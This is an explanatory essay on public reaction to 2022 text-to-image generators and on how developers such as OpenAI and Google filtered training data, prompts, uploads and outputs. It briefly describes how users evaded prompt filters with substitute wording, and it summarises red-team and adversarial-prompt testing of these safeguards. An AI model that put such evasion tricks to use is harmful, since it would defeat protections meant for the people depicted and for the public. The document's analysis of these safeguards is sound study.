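# Public reaction to text-to-image generators in 2022 and the pressure on developers to filter content

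## How text-to-image generators work and where content can be filtered

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Four generators drew most of the attention in 2022: DALL-E 2 from the American company OpenAI, Imagen from Google, Midjourney from a small company of the same name, and Stable Diffusion, which the start-up Stability AI released for anyone to download. People soon used some of these programs to make sexual, violent and racist pictures. Journalists, researchers, online platforms and a member of the US Congress objected, and developers restricted what their generators would produce. The restrictions included content policies, which are written rules on what users may make, and filters, which are automatic checks that remove or refuse material.

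The common assumption that public outcry led developers to add filters is hard to check, because a developer can filter in several places, at different times and for different reasons, and people outside the company mostly notice the refused requests.

### From noise to picture

All four generators were diffusion models, which Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) describe in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* as "nothing more than image denoisers". Training uses a very large collection of pictures with captions. The training software mixes a random amount of noise into a picture and has the model estimate that noise. The noisy picture is x′ = √a·x + √(1−a)·ε, where x is the original, ε is random noise, and a ranges from 1 (the original picture) to 0 (only noise). The software then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the squared difference between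 the real noise and the estimate, and moves on to the next picture. The model also receives the caption, converted into a list of numbers, so it learns which shapes and colours go with which words.

Making a new picture means running this in reverse. The software begins with pure noise that has no picture underneath, applies the model to strip a little of the noise away, and repeats until an image is left. The user's prompt now takes the caption's place and pulls each step towards the kind of picture that had similar captions in training. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives the mathematical version, a random process simulated backwards from noise to data. (OpenAI has since changed method. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers a generator built into a language model, with no separate diffusion model. The places where a company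 can filter stayed much the same.)

This procedure does not separate acceptable pictures from unacceptable ones. The model learns from whatever is in the collection, and can then combine things that never appeared together. A model trained on pictures of horses and of lunar landscapes can produce a horse on the moon. In the same way, a model trained on press photographs and pornography can put a politician's face on a naked body.

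Generators also copy training images outright, though rarely. Nasr and colleagues picked the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. They recovered somewhat more than a hundred near-identical copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen together, even though they targeted the images most likely to be copied. Recombining training images matters more for offensive content. For example, Stable Diffusion could produce a fully recognisable photograph of Barack Obama that didn't closely match any single picture in its training data.

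### What the training data held

OpenAI kept DALL-E 2's training images private. Outsiders could inspect the data behind Stable Diffusion and part of the data behind Imagen, because both came from LAION, a German non-profit that publishes large image-and-caption datasets. LAION-400M, released in 2021, lists about 414 million web images with their alt text, the descriptions that web pages supply for people who cannot see the images. LAION took the pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and dropped those that scored below 0.3 on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches a picture.

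Within weeks, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe audited the dataset in *Multimodal datasets* (2021). They typed ordinary words into LAION's own search page. "Big", "small", "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty", "mummy", "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) and "Latina" all returned images from pornographic sites, and the results included explicit rape scenes and doctored photographs of female celebrities.

Search results can be skewed, so they also counted captions. They pulled every entry whose caption contained a given word, then checked its caption and web address for seven terms such as "porn", "sex" and "rape". For "Desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, 34.1% of 34,516 entries contained one of the terms. The share was 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.4% for "nun". LAION had estimated that NSFW material ("not safe for work", the usual label for nude, sexual or gory pictures) made up under 1%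 of the whole dataset. The count is crude because two of the seven terms were "hot" and "adult", which appear in many harmless captions, and if the check matched parts of words, "photo" and "hotel" counted as well. The more damaging finding is that LAION's automatic NSFW tag rated 9,327 of the 11,782 "Desi" entries that contained one of the terms as unlikely to be NSFW, so anyone who relied on the tag to clean the data would have kept most of them.

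The CLIP score could also rank an inaccurate caption above an accurate one. Birhane and colleagues tested it on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption describing her as an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, while one describing her as a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION's threshold would have rejected the first caption and kept the second.

They also warned that models trained on such data could produce explicit and perhaps illegal images. They published this warning in October 2021, six months before OpenAI first showed DALL-E 2 outside the company, so no developer in 2022 could plausibly claim that the problem was unforeseen.

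LAION's next dataset was far larger. *LAION-5B*, by Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, describes 5.85 billion image-text pairs. About 3% of the images, or some 175 million, were detected as NSFW. LAION tagged these but left them in so that users could decide for themselves whether to use them. It recommended the dataset for academic research only, but Stability AI's product was still built using it. LAION tried to remove illegal images, but researchers later found child sexual abuse material in the dataset.

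### Five points of control

Developers can filter the training data, prompts, uploaded images and finished pictures, and they can also act on users' accounts. Checking a prompt can give a different result from checking the picture, because the same words can describe different scenes. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the safety document for DALL-E 2's successor, includes the prompt "two men chasing a woman as she runs away". This could describe a film still, a game of tag or the start of an assault. An early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes returned suggestive pictures for it.

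Removing images before training has the deepest effect, because a model trained without pornography has little to build it from, however the prompt is worded. But this filter can't prevent harmful images made from harmless parts, such as a fake photograph of a politician in handcuffs, which requires only ordinary news pictures. It can also miss harmful captions if it examines only images. *Into the LAION's Den*, a 2023 study by Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues of the text in two LAION datasets, found hateful and aggressive captions even after strict filtering by image. Filters also discard harmless images, which made up most of the roughly 5% of data that OpenAI removed for DALL-E 2. For DALL-E 3, the company loosened its broad filters, partly because they had removed images of women disproportionately. In the chase example, a training-data filter removes sexual pictures that might otherwise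 influence the result, but it keeps pictures of running men and frightened women, because the model could draw little without such ordinary images.

A prompt filter blocks requests based on their wording, using a list of banned words, a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories), or both. It takes little computation because it runs before the generator does, and it stops blunt requests. People get around it with what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for "blood". A ban on "blood" also blocks a request for a blood drive poster. The chase prompt contains no word that anyone would think of banning. In DALL-E 3, OpenAI had its chatbot ChatGPT rewrite prompts before they reached the generator, which could turn the chase into friends playing tag. In early trials, the rewriting sometimes added people to scenes that the user had wanted empty.

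Many generators also accept a photograph and alter it. People can use this to make a fake nude of a classmate, which a check on uploads can prevent by refusing to undress anyone. Developers can also look for child abuse images by hash matching, in which software computes a short fingerprint of each upload and compares it with the fingerprints of known files. Hash matching finds only known files, so OpenAI pairs it with a classifier for new ones, according to *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). None of these checks can establish whether the person in a photograph agreed to the edit, and a cautious check will reject a parent's beach pictures. If a user attaches a photograph of a colleague to the chase prompt and asks for her to be the woman, the words and the photograph are each harmless, and only a check that examines them together has a chance of catching the threat.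 OpenAI runs such a check in its current service.

The output filter examines the finished picture before the user gets it. It is the only one of the five controls that checks what the generator made, so it can catch a suggestive picture that came from an innocent prompt. In OpenAI's tests of DALL-E 3, the final classifier caught 93.9% of sexual or nude pictures in one test set. On 64 hard cases, many with only a small offensive area, it caught 78.1%, up from 1.6% for the first version. On another set it wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless pictures, which would annoy many users if that rate held in ordinary use. The filter that came with Stable Diffusion also made such mistakes, and once replaced a picture of dolphins with a black square, as Boykis describes in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*. If the chase came out with the woman half dressed, DALL-E 3's filter would probably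 catch it, and the system would then run the prompt again while steering away from such images. A fully clothed and frightening chase would pass a nudity check. Whether a violence check should stop it depends on whether it is a film poster or a threat, and the same picture could be used for either.

Developers can take a user's overall behavior into account only by filtering at the account level. One request for a picture of a chase means little, but forty versions with the same woman's face suggest a purpose. Developers can cap the number of pictures, as OpenAI did in the DALL-E 2 trial according to the technology news site The Decoder, and can suspend users who break the rules. But suspension comes after the picture exists, and OpenAI acknowledges that some banned users return under new accounts. False alarms are also common. Jang (2022) wrote in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that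 OpenAI had flagged under 0.05% of the pictures that early users downloaded or shared, and that human reviewers confirmed only about 30% of the flags. Without the reviewers, more than two-thirds of suspensions would have been based on unconfirmed flags. The low overall flag rate was also a poor guide to how the general public would behave, because the early users were a small group whom OpenAI had chosen as trustworthy.

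### Hosted services and open weights

The number of the five controls a developer has depends on how it releases the generator. In a hosted service, the model runs on the developer's computers and users reach it through a website or an app. Every request passes through any checks the developer has installed, and the developer can change those checks quickly.

OpenAI's current service uses several layers of checks. To test them for its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), the company wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and ran them through the whole system. With the main model, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the checks blocked 21.9%, and a forbidden picture got through in 1.09% of cases. For sexual content, the failure rate was 0.52%. Ordinary users rarely write such prompts, so the failure rate in normal use must be much lower. But people now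 make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At that volume, one failure in a million would still mean 4,000 forbidden pictures a week.

Developers can instead publish the model's weights, so that anyone can run the generator on their own computer and alter it. This is called open weights, and Stable Diffusion is the best-known case from 2022. Checks on prompts, uploads and finished pictures are separate software, so anyone running the model themselves can leave them out, and the developer has no account to suspend. Boykis noted that the downloadable Stable Diffusion model came with no output filter, while the version in a popular software library had one.

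The effect of filtering the training data remains by default when a model's weights are released, because it is in the weights themselves, but further training can reverse it. OpenAI deliberately set its DALL-E 2 filter to remove too much, reasoning that a developer can always train a model on more data later, while removing what it has already learned is much harder. With open weights, this works against the developer, because anyone with a collection of the missing pictures can train the model on them. The developer also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

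Publishing training data also lets outsiders examine it. Birhane and colleagues could audit LAION-400M only because LAION had published it, and they praised that decision while condemning the dataset's contents. Schuhmann and colleagues make the same argument for openness against companies that offer a generator but withhold its training data. Nobody outside OpenAI could search DALL-E 2's training images in the same way, so the public knows about their faults mainly from what the company chose to write.

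### How to tell whether pressure caused a filter

Two kinds of pressure might have led developers to filter content. Reputational pressure is the risk of losing users, partners, investors or standing because of what a generator produces. Legislative pressure comes from laws, bills, and legislators' public demands for official action. A newspaper story about violent pictures is an example of reputational pressure, and a letter from a member of Congress is an example of legislative pressure, though the letter can also damage a developer's reputation if published.

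Timing is the easiest evidence to get of whether public reaction led to a filter. If a company installed a filter before the public could use its generator, public reaction to that generator did not cause it. The company may still have been trying to avoid bad headlines, since companies knew from the 2021 audit what to expect. A filter that appeared a few weeks after criticism may already have been in preparation for months.

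Developers' stated reasons help to fill the gap, though some are better evidence than others. Any company will say it cares about safety, whether or not critics pressured it, so a general statement of that sort is weak evidence. An admission that particular critics prompted a particular change is much stronger. Developers also filter for reasons that have little to do with offensive pictures. OpenAI removed near-duplicate images from DALL-E 2's training data because it wanted the model to produce original pictures, and because copied ones could raise legal questions about copyright and privacy.

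Comparing companies is the best way to avoid an overly simple explanation of why developers add filters. If two developers faced similar criticism and only one added a filter, criticism alone does not explain the filter. If a developer that nobody had criticized added the same filter, it had some other reason, perhaps a business plan or habit. OpenAI has written that it often launches new models under stricter policies and adjusts those policies as it learns about the risks. A rule that the company relaxes after complaints may therefore have been relaxed without them.

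There is fairly good evidence that criticism led LAION to change its practice. The audit appeared in October 2021, and LAION-5B followed in 2022 with better tagging of inappropriate images. Schuhmann and colleagues cite the audit and write that the new tagging was "motivated by these findings". The third test, comparison with another publisher, isn't possible because no one else published open data on that scale. LAION also did less than the critics wanted, since it improved the labels but left the tagged pictures in the dataset.

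## April to July 2022: OpenAI restricts DALL-E 2 before the public can use it

OpenAI began previewing DALL-E 2 to a small group of trusted users in April 2022, after outside researchers had tested it. It then admitted people in batches until it opened the system to everyone in September. Most of the restrictions were in force before the first batch arrived, and so before users' pictures could draw complaints. But OpenAI kept changing the rules through the spring and summer, sometimes loosening them.

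### What testers could do in April

About 400 people had access to DALL-E 2 at first, for non-commercial purposes only, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). Half of them worked for OpenAI. The rest were ten creatives, a few researchers and 165 "company friends", including board members and a few Microsoft employees, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*. OpenAI (2022) later put the April group at 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, which fits if it left out its own staff. On these numbers, more than four in five of the testers who did not work for OpenAI already had some tie to it. Such a group was unlikely to cause a scandal or to show OpenAI how strangers would misuse the generator.

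Testers had to accept a content policy. Mozilla Foundation's *Computer says no* quotes its opening line, which barred users from making, uploading or sharing anything that was not "G-rated", the American label for films suitable for children. The policy then listed eleven forbidden categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult material, shocking material, illegal activity, deception, politics, public and personal health, and spam. The law required nothing like this. An election cartoon, a battle scene and a nude in the manner of Titian would all probably have broken the policy. OpenAI has edited its launch page, *DALL·E 2*, since April, but the limits on violent, hateful and adult images were already there when only trusted users had access. ETCentric's *DALL-E 2 by OpenAI Creates Images Based on Descriptions* quoted the main safety passage, including those limits, at that time.

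OpenAI used what it called "advanced techniques" to stop DALL-E 2 from producing photorealistic faces of real people. It also told testers not to share realistic faces of anyone, even people who did not exist. In *Playing with DALL·E 2*, an early tester describes asking for four people playing poker and getting figures that barely looked human. The tester wondered whether OpenAI had removed most pictures of people from the training data. Then the prompt "the concept of beauty" returned very realistic women putting on make-up. DALL-E 2 could already draw convincing faces, but the tester was not allowed to post them, so people outside the test did not see them.

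The prompt filter could block harmless requests. A journalist with access reported in Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* that "shooting" was a blocked word. The tester who had asked for poker players found that DALL-E 2 refused "22 bucks in a glass of covid", then "22 bucks in a glass of guidelines", and any request that mentioned DALL-E by name. A commenter guessed that 22 had triggered the filter because it is a bullet calibre. The Mozilla Foundation's writer checked the eleven categories to see which one a prompt containing "environmental degradation" might have broken, and was left with more questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a help article, *I received a warning while using DALL·E 2. Will I be banned?*, that it had built the filter to err on the side of caution and that innocent prompts sometimes set it off. Suspensions were automatic, but staff reviewed them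 afterwards and restored the accounts of users who had done nothing wrong.

OpenAI's limit of 50 images a day per tester was a practical measure rather than a safety one. NPR (2022), which had access during the trial, explained that it was there to ease the load on the company's servers.

### The red team and the reasons for a slow release

In February 2022, two months before the preview, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to act as a red team and look for harmful behaviour in DALL-E 2. One of their main recommendations was to give only trusted users access at first, and Vox credited OpenAI with taking that advice.

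OpenAI let DALL-E 2 generate faces but stopped testers from publishing them. Some members of its 23-person red team had told WIRED that they recommended releasing the model without the ability to generate faces, according to Screenshot's *AI art generator DALL·E mini is spewing awfully racist images*. WIRED spoke to roughly half the team, so the recommendation may have come from only a handful of people. It also reported that in early tests DALL-E 2 tended to draw white men by default, oversexualised women and reinforced racial stereotypes. The ban on publishing faces kept embarrassing pictures off social media during the trial, but it left the biased behaviour in place for everyone OpenAI admitted later.

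Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, gave Vox two reasons for letting anyone use DALL-E 2 at all. The first was that a small group of users would reveal problems the company could not predict. The second was competition, as some of OpenAI's researchers wanted to release the generator because "they were seeing that others were catching up". Vox was not convinced by the first reason, since OpenAI already knew about many of the problems and had no solution for them. OpenAI had also written in its risk document that showing what DALL-E 2 could do might lead others to invest more in similar technology, even if the preview itself did no harm.

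OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, its earlier text generator, explains the cautious rollout of DALL-E 2 better than competition does. Competition explains the timing of the release, but it explains the restrictions only in that they made an early release easier to defend. OpenAI had let selected businesses use GPT-3 commercially while scholars were still studying its biases, including a tendency to associate Muslims with violence and terrorism. In 2021 a Vox journalist asked Sandhini Agarwal, a researcher on OpenAI's policy team, whether it made sense to allow commercial use before that research was finished. Agarwal conceded the point and said that "maybe that should change for future models". DALL-E 2 was the next big generator, and OpenAI did not allow commercial use at first. One conversation can't have decided the company's release plans, but it is fairly good evidence that the people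 who planned DALL-E 2 had criticism of GPT-3 in mind.

### How OpenAI filtered the training data

Of OpenAI's restrictions on DALL-E 2, the training-data filter is the least likely to have been a response to public reaction to the model, because it had to be ready before training began. In a technical post, OpenAI described building image classifiers for graphic violence and sexual content and using them to filter hundreds of millions of captioned images.

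OpenAI staff first defined each category, then gathered a few hundred examples, some that fitted the definition and some that did not. These were too few to teach a classifier what violence looks like in every style and setting, and labelling the whole collection by hand was impractical. OpenAI therefore used active learning in two ways. In active learning, software chooses the unlabelled pictures from which the classifier would learn most, and people label only those.

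One method aimed to reduce false alarms. OpenAI set the classifier to flag nearly everything that might be violent or sexual, and people labelled the flagged pictures. Each harmless picture they found corrected a mistake, for instance if the classifier had mistaken wrestlers for a couple having sex. Most of the flagged pictures were harmless, so the labellers also saw fewer disturbing ones. But because they only looked at flagged pictures, this method could not find the offensive pictures that the classifier missed.

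To find pictures that the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it, each on a different part of the labelled examples, and tested each version on the rest. The versions repeatedly marked certain violent or sexual pictures as harmless. The software then searched the unlabelled collection for similar pictures, and people labelled the results. For example, if the classifier tended to overlook violence in old engravings, the search would find more old engravings. OpenAI had enough computing power to do all this in minutes.

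Finally, OpenAI ran the finished classifiers over the whole dataset and removed pictures that scored above a threshold. It set the threshold low, favoring recall over precision, so the filter would catch nearly all of the bad pictures but also remove more harmless ones.

That choice removes many harmless pictures when bad ones are rare. In an invented example, a collection of a million pictures contains 10,000 violent or sexual ones. A filter that catches 99% of them removes 9,900. If it also wrongly removes 4% of the 990,000 harmless pictures, that is another 39,600. The filter has then removed about 5% of the collection, and four-fifths of what it removed was harmless. OpenAI's real result was similar, and the 5% of its data that it removed must have been at least ten million pictures.

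OpenAI tested the filter on GLIDE, its previous text-to-image generator. It trained two copies with identical settings, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. Given prompts for explicit or graphic pictures, the filtered copy generally produced less of that material. OpenAI published no figure for how much less, and the result is only indirect evidence about DALL-E 2. OpenAI had already used the same approach to filter data for GLIDE, whose paper came out in December 2021, so the company was probably filtering for sex and violence months before anyone outside it saw a picture from DALL-E 2.

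OpenAI removed almost a quarter of the dataset as near-duplicates, about five times as much as it removed for sexual or violent content. An earlier model had sometimes reproduced its training pictures, nearly all of them simple graphics that existed in many versions, such as a clock face showing different hours. Checking every pair of pictures would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so OpenAI grouped similar pictures into clusters and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. In a trial on part of the data, clustering the pictures once found 85% of the duplicate pairs, and combining the results of five different clusterings found 97%. After removing the duplicates, OpenAI ran 50,000 prompts from the training data and found no copied pictures. Human judges slightly preferred the pictures from the model trained on less data.

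### Why the filter removed women

OpenAI compared the two GLIDE models and found a difference it had not expected. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on all the data drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men.

OpenAI suspected two causes. Images on the internet show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so even a perfect filter for sexual content would delete more pictures of women. The classifiers might also have been biased, and more likely to label a picture sexual if it showed a woman. The filter looked only at images, but every image had a caption, so OpenAI measured the effect by counting how often chosen words appeared in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" appeared 14% less often after filtering, and "man" 6% less often.

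If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, 86 uses of "woman" would remain for every 94 of "man", a relative loss of about 8.5%. That is not nearly enough to turn a majority of men into almost all men in the pictures of chief executives. But the count covers every caption containing the word, and the filter may have removed a much larger share of some kinds of picture than of others. The generator may also exaggerate imbalances in its training data. OpenAI described the word counts as only a proxy for bias.

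OpenAI could have dealt with this by loosening the filter. Instead it kept the filter and gave more weight in training to the kinds of picture that the filter had thinned out. The weight for each picture is

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

To get these probabilities, OpenAI took equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained another classifier to predict which dataset each picture came from. Pictures of a kind that the filter often deleted are scarcer in the filtered dataset, so the classifier gives them a higher probability of coming from the unfiltered one. If that probability is 0.8 for a picture, the probability for the filtered dataset is 0.2, and the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. When training the image generator, OpenAI multiplies the error on that picture by 4, which has the same effect as showing the picture to the model four times.

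OpenAI illustrated the idea with cats and dogs. If a filter removes half of 100 cat pictures and three-quarters of 100 dog pictures, 50 cats and 25 dogs remain, and a model trained on them would draw too many cats. Counting every dog twice restores the balance. The formula gives the same result. Dogs were half of the original pictures and are a third of the remaining ones, so the probability that a dog picture comes from the original set is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, and its weight is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. For cats, the probability is 3/7 and the weight is 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, and the weighted totals are both 37.5 (25 × 1.5 and 50 × 0.75).

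This only works if the classifier is fairly weak. Every picture that survived the filter is in both datasets, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give all the survivors the same weight, and nothing would change. OpenAI wanted a classifier that could distinguish only broad kinds of picture, so it trained one simple layer on top of a small version of CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text.

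With the weights applied, the filter's effect on the words "man" and "woman" nearly vanished. Their losses shrank to 1% and −1%, where a negative loss means that the word became slightly more common. It is uncertain which word had which figure, because OpenAI's post mixes up the earlier losses at this point. It gives them as 14% for "man" and 6% for "woman", the reverse of what it said a few paragraphs before. The first version must be the right one, because it fits both the male chief executives and OpenAI's explanation for them.

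Reweighting makes the remaining pictures of women count for more, but it cannot restore the deleted ones. OpenAI aimed only to make the filtered model no more biased than an unfiltered one, which already drew mostly male chief executives. DALL-E 2 therefore still produced common stereotypes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* noted that it drew flight attendants as women and judges as men. OpenAI had disclosed this itself. When Vox criticised DALL-E 2 for stereotyped pictures of lawyers and flight attendants, it took the pictures from the company's own "Risks and Limitations" document.

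### The harmful images collected in February 2022

People have to supply and label the examples that such classifiers learn from. Perrigo (2023) reported in the TIME investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that the outsourcing firm Sama had collected sexual and violent images for OpenAI, some of them illegal under US law.

Most of TIME's article is about text labeling. In late 2021 OpenAI contracted with Sama, which employed workers in Kenya, to label written descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels for a detector for ChatGPT. In a separate pilot project in February 2022, Sama delivered 1,400 images to OpenAI for $787.50, about 56 cents each, according to a billing document that TIME reviewed. The document listed some of the images under OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI told TIME that it had never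 intended anyone to collect such material and that there had been a miscommunication. It also said that it had not opened the files in question and so could not confirm what was in them.

OpenAI did not say what these images were for, and Perrigo does not link them to DALL-E 2, though readers could easily assume that they trained its filter. OpenAI encouraged that assumption a little by saying that child abuse images were "not needed as an input to our pretraining filters", which suggests that the other images might have been. But the red team was already testing DALL-E 2 in February, so a sample batch delivered that month probably came too late to clean the data for the model they were testing. It could still have helped with a later filter.

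The article came out in January 2023, so it cannot have influenced any rule that OpenAI made in 2022. An earlier TIME investigation may have affected the contractor, Sama. On 14 February 2022 TIME described the conditions under which Sama's staff moderated content for Facebook. Three days later Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the firm would wind down its work for OpenAI. Four employees told Perrigo that managers had given the Facebook story as the reason, while Sama said that its team in East Africa had objected to collecting illegal images. Both reasons may be true. If the employees are right, OpenAI lost a supplier of labelled data for its safety tools because of bad press, two months before DALL-E 2's preview.

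### What the May figures measured

The misuse figures Jang reported date from 18 May, when testers had made 3 million images. The flag rate was under 0.05%, and about 30% of the flags were confirmed. The Decoder took 0.05% of 3 million, which is 1,500, then 30% of that, and concluded that 450 images had broken the rules. It repeated the figure a month later in *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022).

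The calculation uses the wrong total, because the 0.05% applies only to images that testers downloaded or shared. OpenAI did not say how many those were. DALL-E 2 returned up to ten pictures for each prompt at the time, and people presumably kept the best one or two. If testers saved or shared a tenth of the 3 million, at most 150 images were flagged and about 45 confirmed. Nobody can estimate from these figures how many of the other 2.7 million broke the rules, because the figures leave out any forbidden picture that a tester viewed but did not save or share.

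The figures also depend on how well OpenAI detected violations, because they leave out any that nobody flagged. They show that testers rarely published anything OpenAI objected to, but they are weak evidence of how often DALL-E 2 produced offensive pictures. OpenAI still seems to have found them encouraging, since it announced in the same post that it would admit up to 1,000 new users a week.

### Looser rules on faces and a change for bias

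In May OpenAI was still asking testers not to share realistic faces, citing bias. It dropped the request on 21 June, telling testers in an email obtained by Vice that they could now share realistic faces of people who did not exist. (The Decoder reported that DALL-E 2 could now generate faces, but it had always been able to.) OpenAI credited two new safeguards for the change. DALL-E 2 now rejected attempts to depict any public figure, including celebrities, where it had previously blocked only politicians. It also refused uploads of human faces, which users might have used to make similar ones.

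The June change made the rules stricter in one respect, by ruling out pictures of actors and singers. It also replaced a promise by testers with automatic checks, which OpenAI would need once it had too many users to know personally. But both safeguards were against deception and did nothing about bias, the stated reason for the request in May. OpenAI let testers publish realistic faces before it had announced any remedy for the stereotypes.

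OpenAI introduced that remedy in July. When a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter", OpenAI now applied a technique to make the people in the pictures more varied. It changed the system around the model, so it did not have to retrain DALL-E 2. OpenAI did not explain the technique. Researchers experimenting with DALL-E 2 noticed that it seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to users' prompts without notifying them, according to a news summary in the AI Incident Database.

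OpenAI reported that people in its own evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a rise from 1% to 12% and a rise from 5% to 60% are both twelvefold. Outsiders also had no agreed test for checking the company's claim. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, had complained to Vox in the spring that the field lacked standard measures of bias. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder called the change "better than nothing" in The Daily Beast's *Image generators like DALL-E are mimicking our worst biases*, and preferred it to getting only white men. If the researchers were right about the added words, DALL-E 2 had the same biases as before, but users who wrote a plain prompt saw less of them.

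On 20 July, OpenAI turned the DALL-E 2 trial into a paid service. In *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), it promised to invite 1 million people from its waiting list over the following weeks. New users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 a month after that, and could buy 115 more for $15. They could also sell the images they made. OpenAI kept its bans on violent, adult and political content and its blocks on public figures and uploaded faces.

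### Which changes followed criticism

Of these measures, the July change to address bias was most plausibly a response to criticism. The red team had raised the problem by February, and Vox and WIRED wrote about it in the following months. OpenAI said that early users, whom it had invited to test the system, had flagged sensitive and biased images that helped it design and test the fix. It did not mention the press, and it may have been working on the problem before any journalist wrote about it, since it had described the stereotypes at launch. Google took a different approach to the same concern, announcing Imagen in May but not letting outsiders use it.

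OpenAI banned sexual and violent pictures, filtered the training data and limited access to a small group of testers before the public had anything to react to. Outside advice did shape the staged access, but OpenAI had asked for it privately from people it had chosen. The company could follow only the advice it liked, and it did so on faces. Legislative pressure came later. When Representative Anna Eshoo asked for controls on image generators in September 2022, she was objecting to Stable Diffusion, and she mentioned DALL-E 2 favourably.

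OpenAI's users were pushing for fewer restrictions. In September the company began to accept uploads of real people's faces, which it had refused since June. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022) reported that OpenAI cited new methods for detecting misuse. ETCentric's *OpenAI Expands DALL-E 2 Functionality with Facial Uploads* (2022) reported that customers had complained of overzealous policing, and that OpenAI's email to them said many had told the company what they missed. Users still needed permission to upload someone's photograph, though OpenAI had no obvious way to check whether they had it.

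Later that month OpenAI removed the waiting list. By then 1.5 million people were making more than 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). (The timeline now on that page puts the preview in March and the paid beta in June, each a month too early.) OpenAI said that stronger filters had made the wider release possible. It also faced competition. VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist, tests API* discussed the decision alongside the arrival of Midjourney's open beta in July and Stable Diffusion in August, which gave people alternatives to waiting for an invitation from OpenAI.

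## May to August 2022: Google withholds Imagen while DALL-E mini and Midjourney open to the public

In May 2022, while OpenAI was still admitting people to DALL-E 2 in batches, Google announced Imagen but did not let anyone outside the company use it. In June, DALL-E mini, a free imitation of DALL-E by an independent engineer, spread across Twitter with a warning about bias on its page. In July, Midjourney opened to anyone with an account on the chat service Discord. The risks of training on pictures from the web were well known by then, so differences in knowledge do not explain the developers' different choices.

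### Google's reasons for withholding Imagen

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduced Imagen as research rather than as a product. Human judges preferred its pictures to DALL-E 2's, both for quality and for how well they matched the prompt, but the Google team decided not to release the code or a public demo.

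One reason Google withheld Imagen was the risk of misuse, particularly for harassment and misinformation, but the team wrote more about the training data. Google trained Imagen on about 460 million image-text pairs from its internal datasets and about 400 million from LAION-400M. It had removed pornography and toxic language from only part of this data. On the project's web page, *Imagen*, Google Research contrasts the filtered part with LAION-400M, which suggests that it used LAION-400M largely as published.

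Imagen processes prompts with T5-XXL, a language model trained on uncurated web text, so it could pick up stereotypes from text as well as from images. Filtering the images would not have removed the stereotypes that came from text.

In small internal tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Even its pictures of objects and events showed cultural biases. It was also worse at drawing people than at drawing other things. Judges saw an Imagen picture beside a real photograph with the same caption and picked Imagen's as the more real one 39.5% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. The figure rose to 43.9% for captions that did not mention people, so it must have been below 39.5% for captions that did. Google listed this weakness among its reasons for not releasing Imagen, but it is a quality problem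 that might lead a company to withhold a generator regardless of ethical concerns.

Visitors to the web page could build prompts only from a short menu. It allowed 360 combinations, all showing an animal, such as an oil painting of a raccoon in a cowboy hat and a red shirt playing a guitar on a beach.

### The objection that Google knew what was in the data

Google's frankness exposed it to the objection that it had announced a model trained on a dataset it knew contained pornography and racist slurs. The Imagen paper cites Birhane and colleagues' audit of that dataset, LAION-400M. Some coverage was hostile, such as SlashGear's *Cuteness Hides The Sinister Truth About Google's AI Image Tool*, which said Google left people out of its sample pictures because of the stereotypes. That is a plausible guess, but Google's web page does not give that reason.

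Google could have filtered LAION's images before training, as OpenAI had done with its own. Withholding Imagen did prevent the public from being shown pornographic images it generated, but it did nothing for the people in the dataset, including women in the rape images that the auditors found, who had not agreed to any use of those pictures. It also kept outsiders from measuring Imagen's biases. Saharia and colleagues acknowledged this drawback and said they would look for a way to balance outside auditing against the risks of open access.

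The Imagen paper is good evidence that criticism can lead to a restriction, because the team wrote that the audit's finding "informs our assessment that Imagen is not suitable for public use". Fortune (2023) gave much the same account. But the audit concerned a dataset, and Google announced its decision not to release Imagen together with the model, before the public could react to any of its pictures. The audit also seems to have affected only the release, since Google used the data anyway.

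The Decoder's *Imagen* pointed out that DALL-E 2 had the same faults as Google's model, and OpenAI was slowly letting people use it, so the faults alone did not force Google to withhold Imagen. Google had more to lose from an offensive picture because its search engine had billions of users, although it did not give this as a reason.

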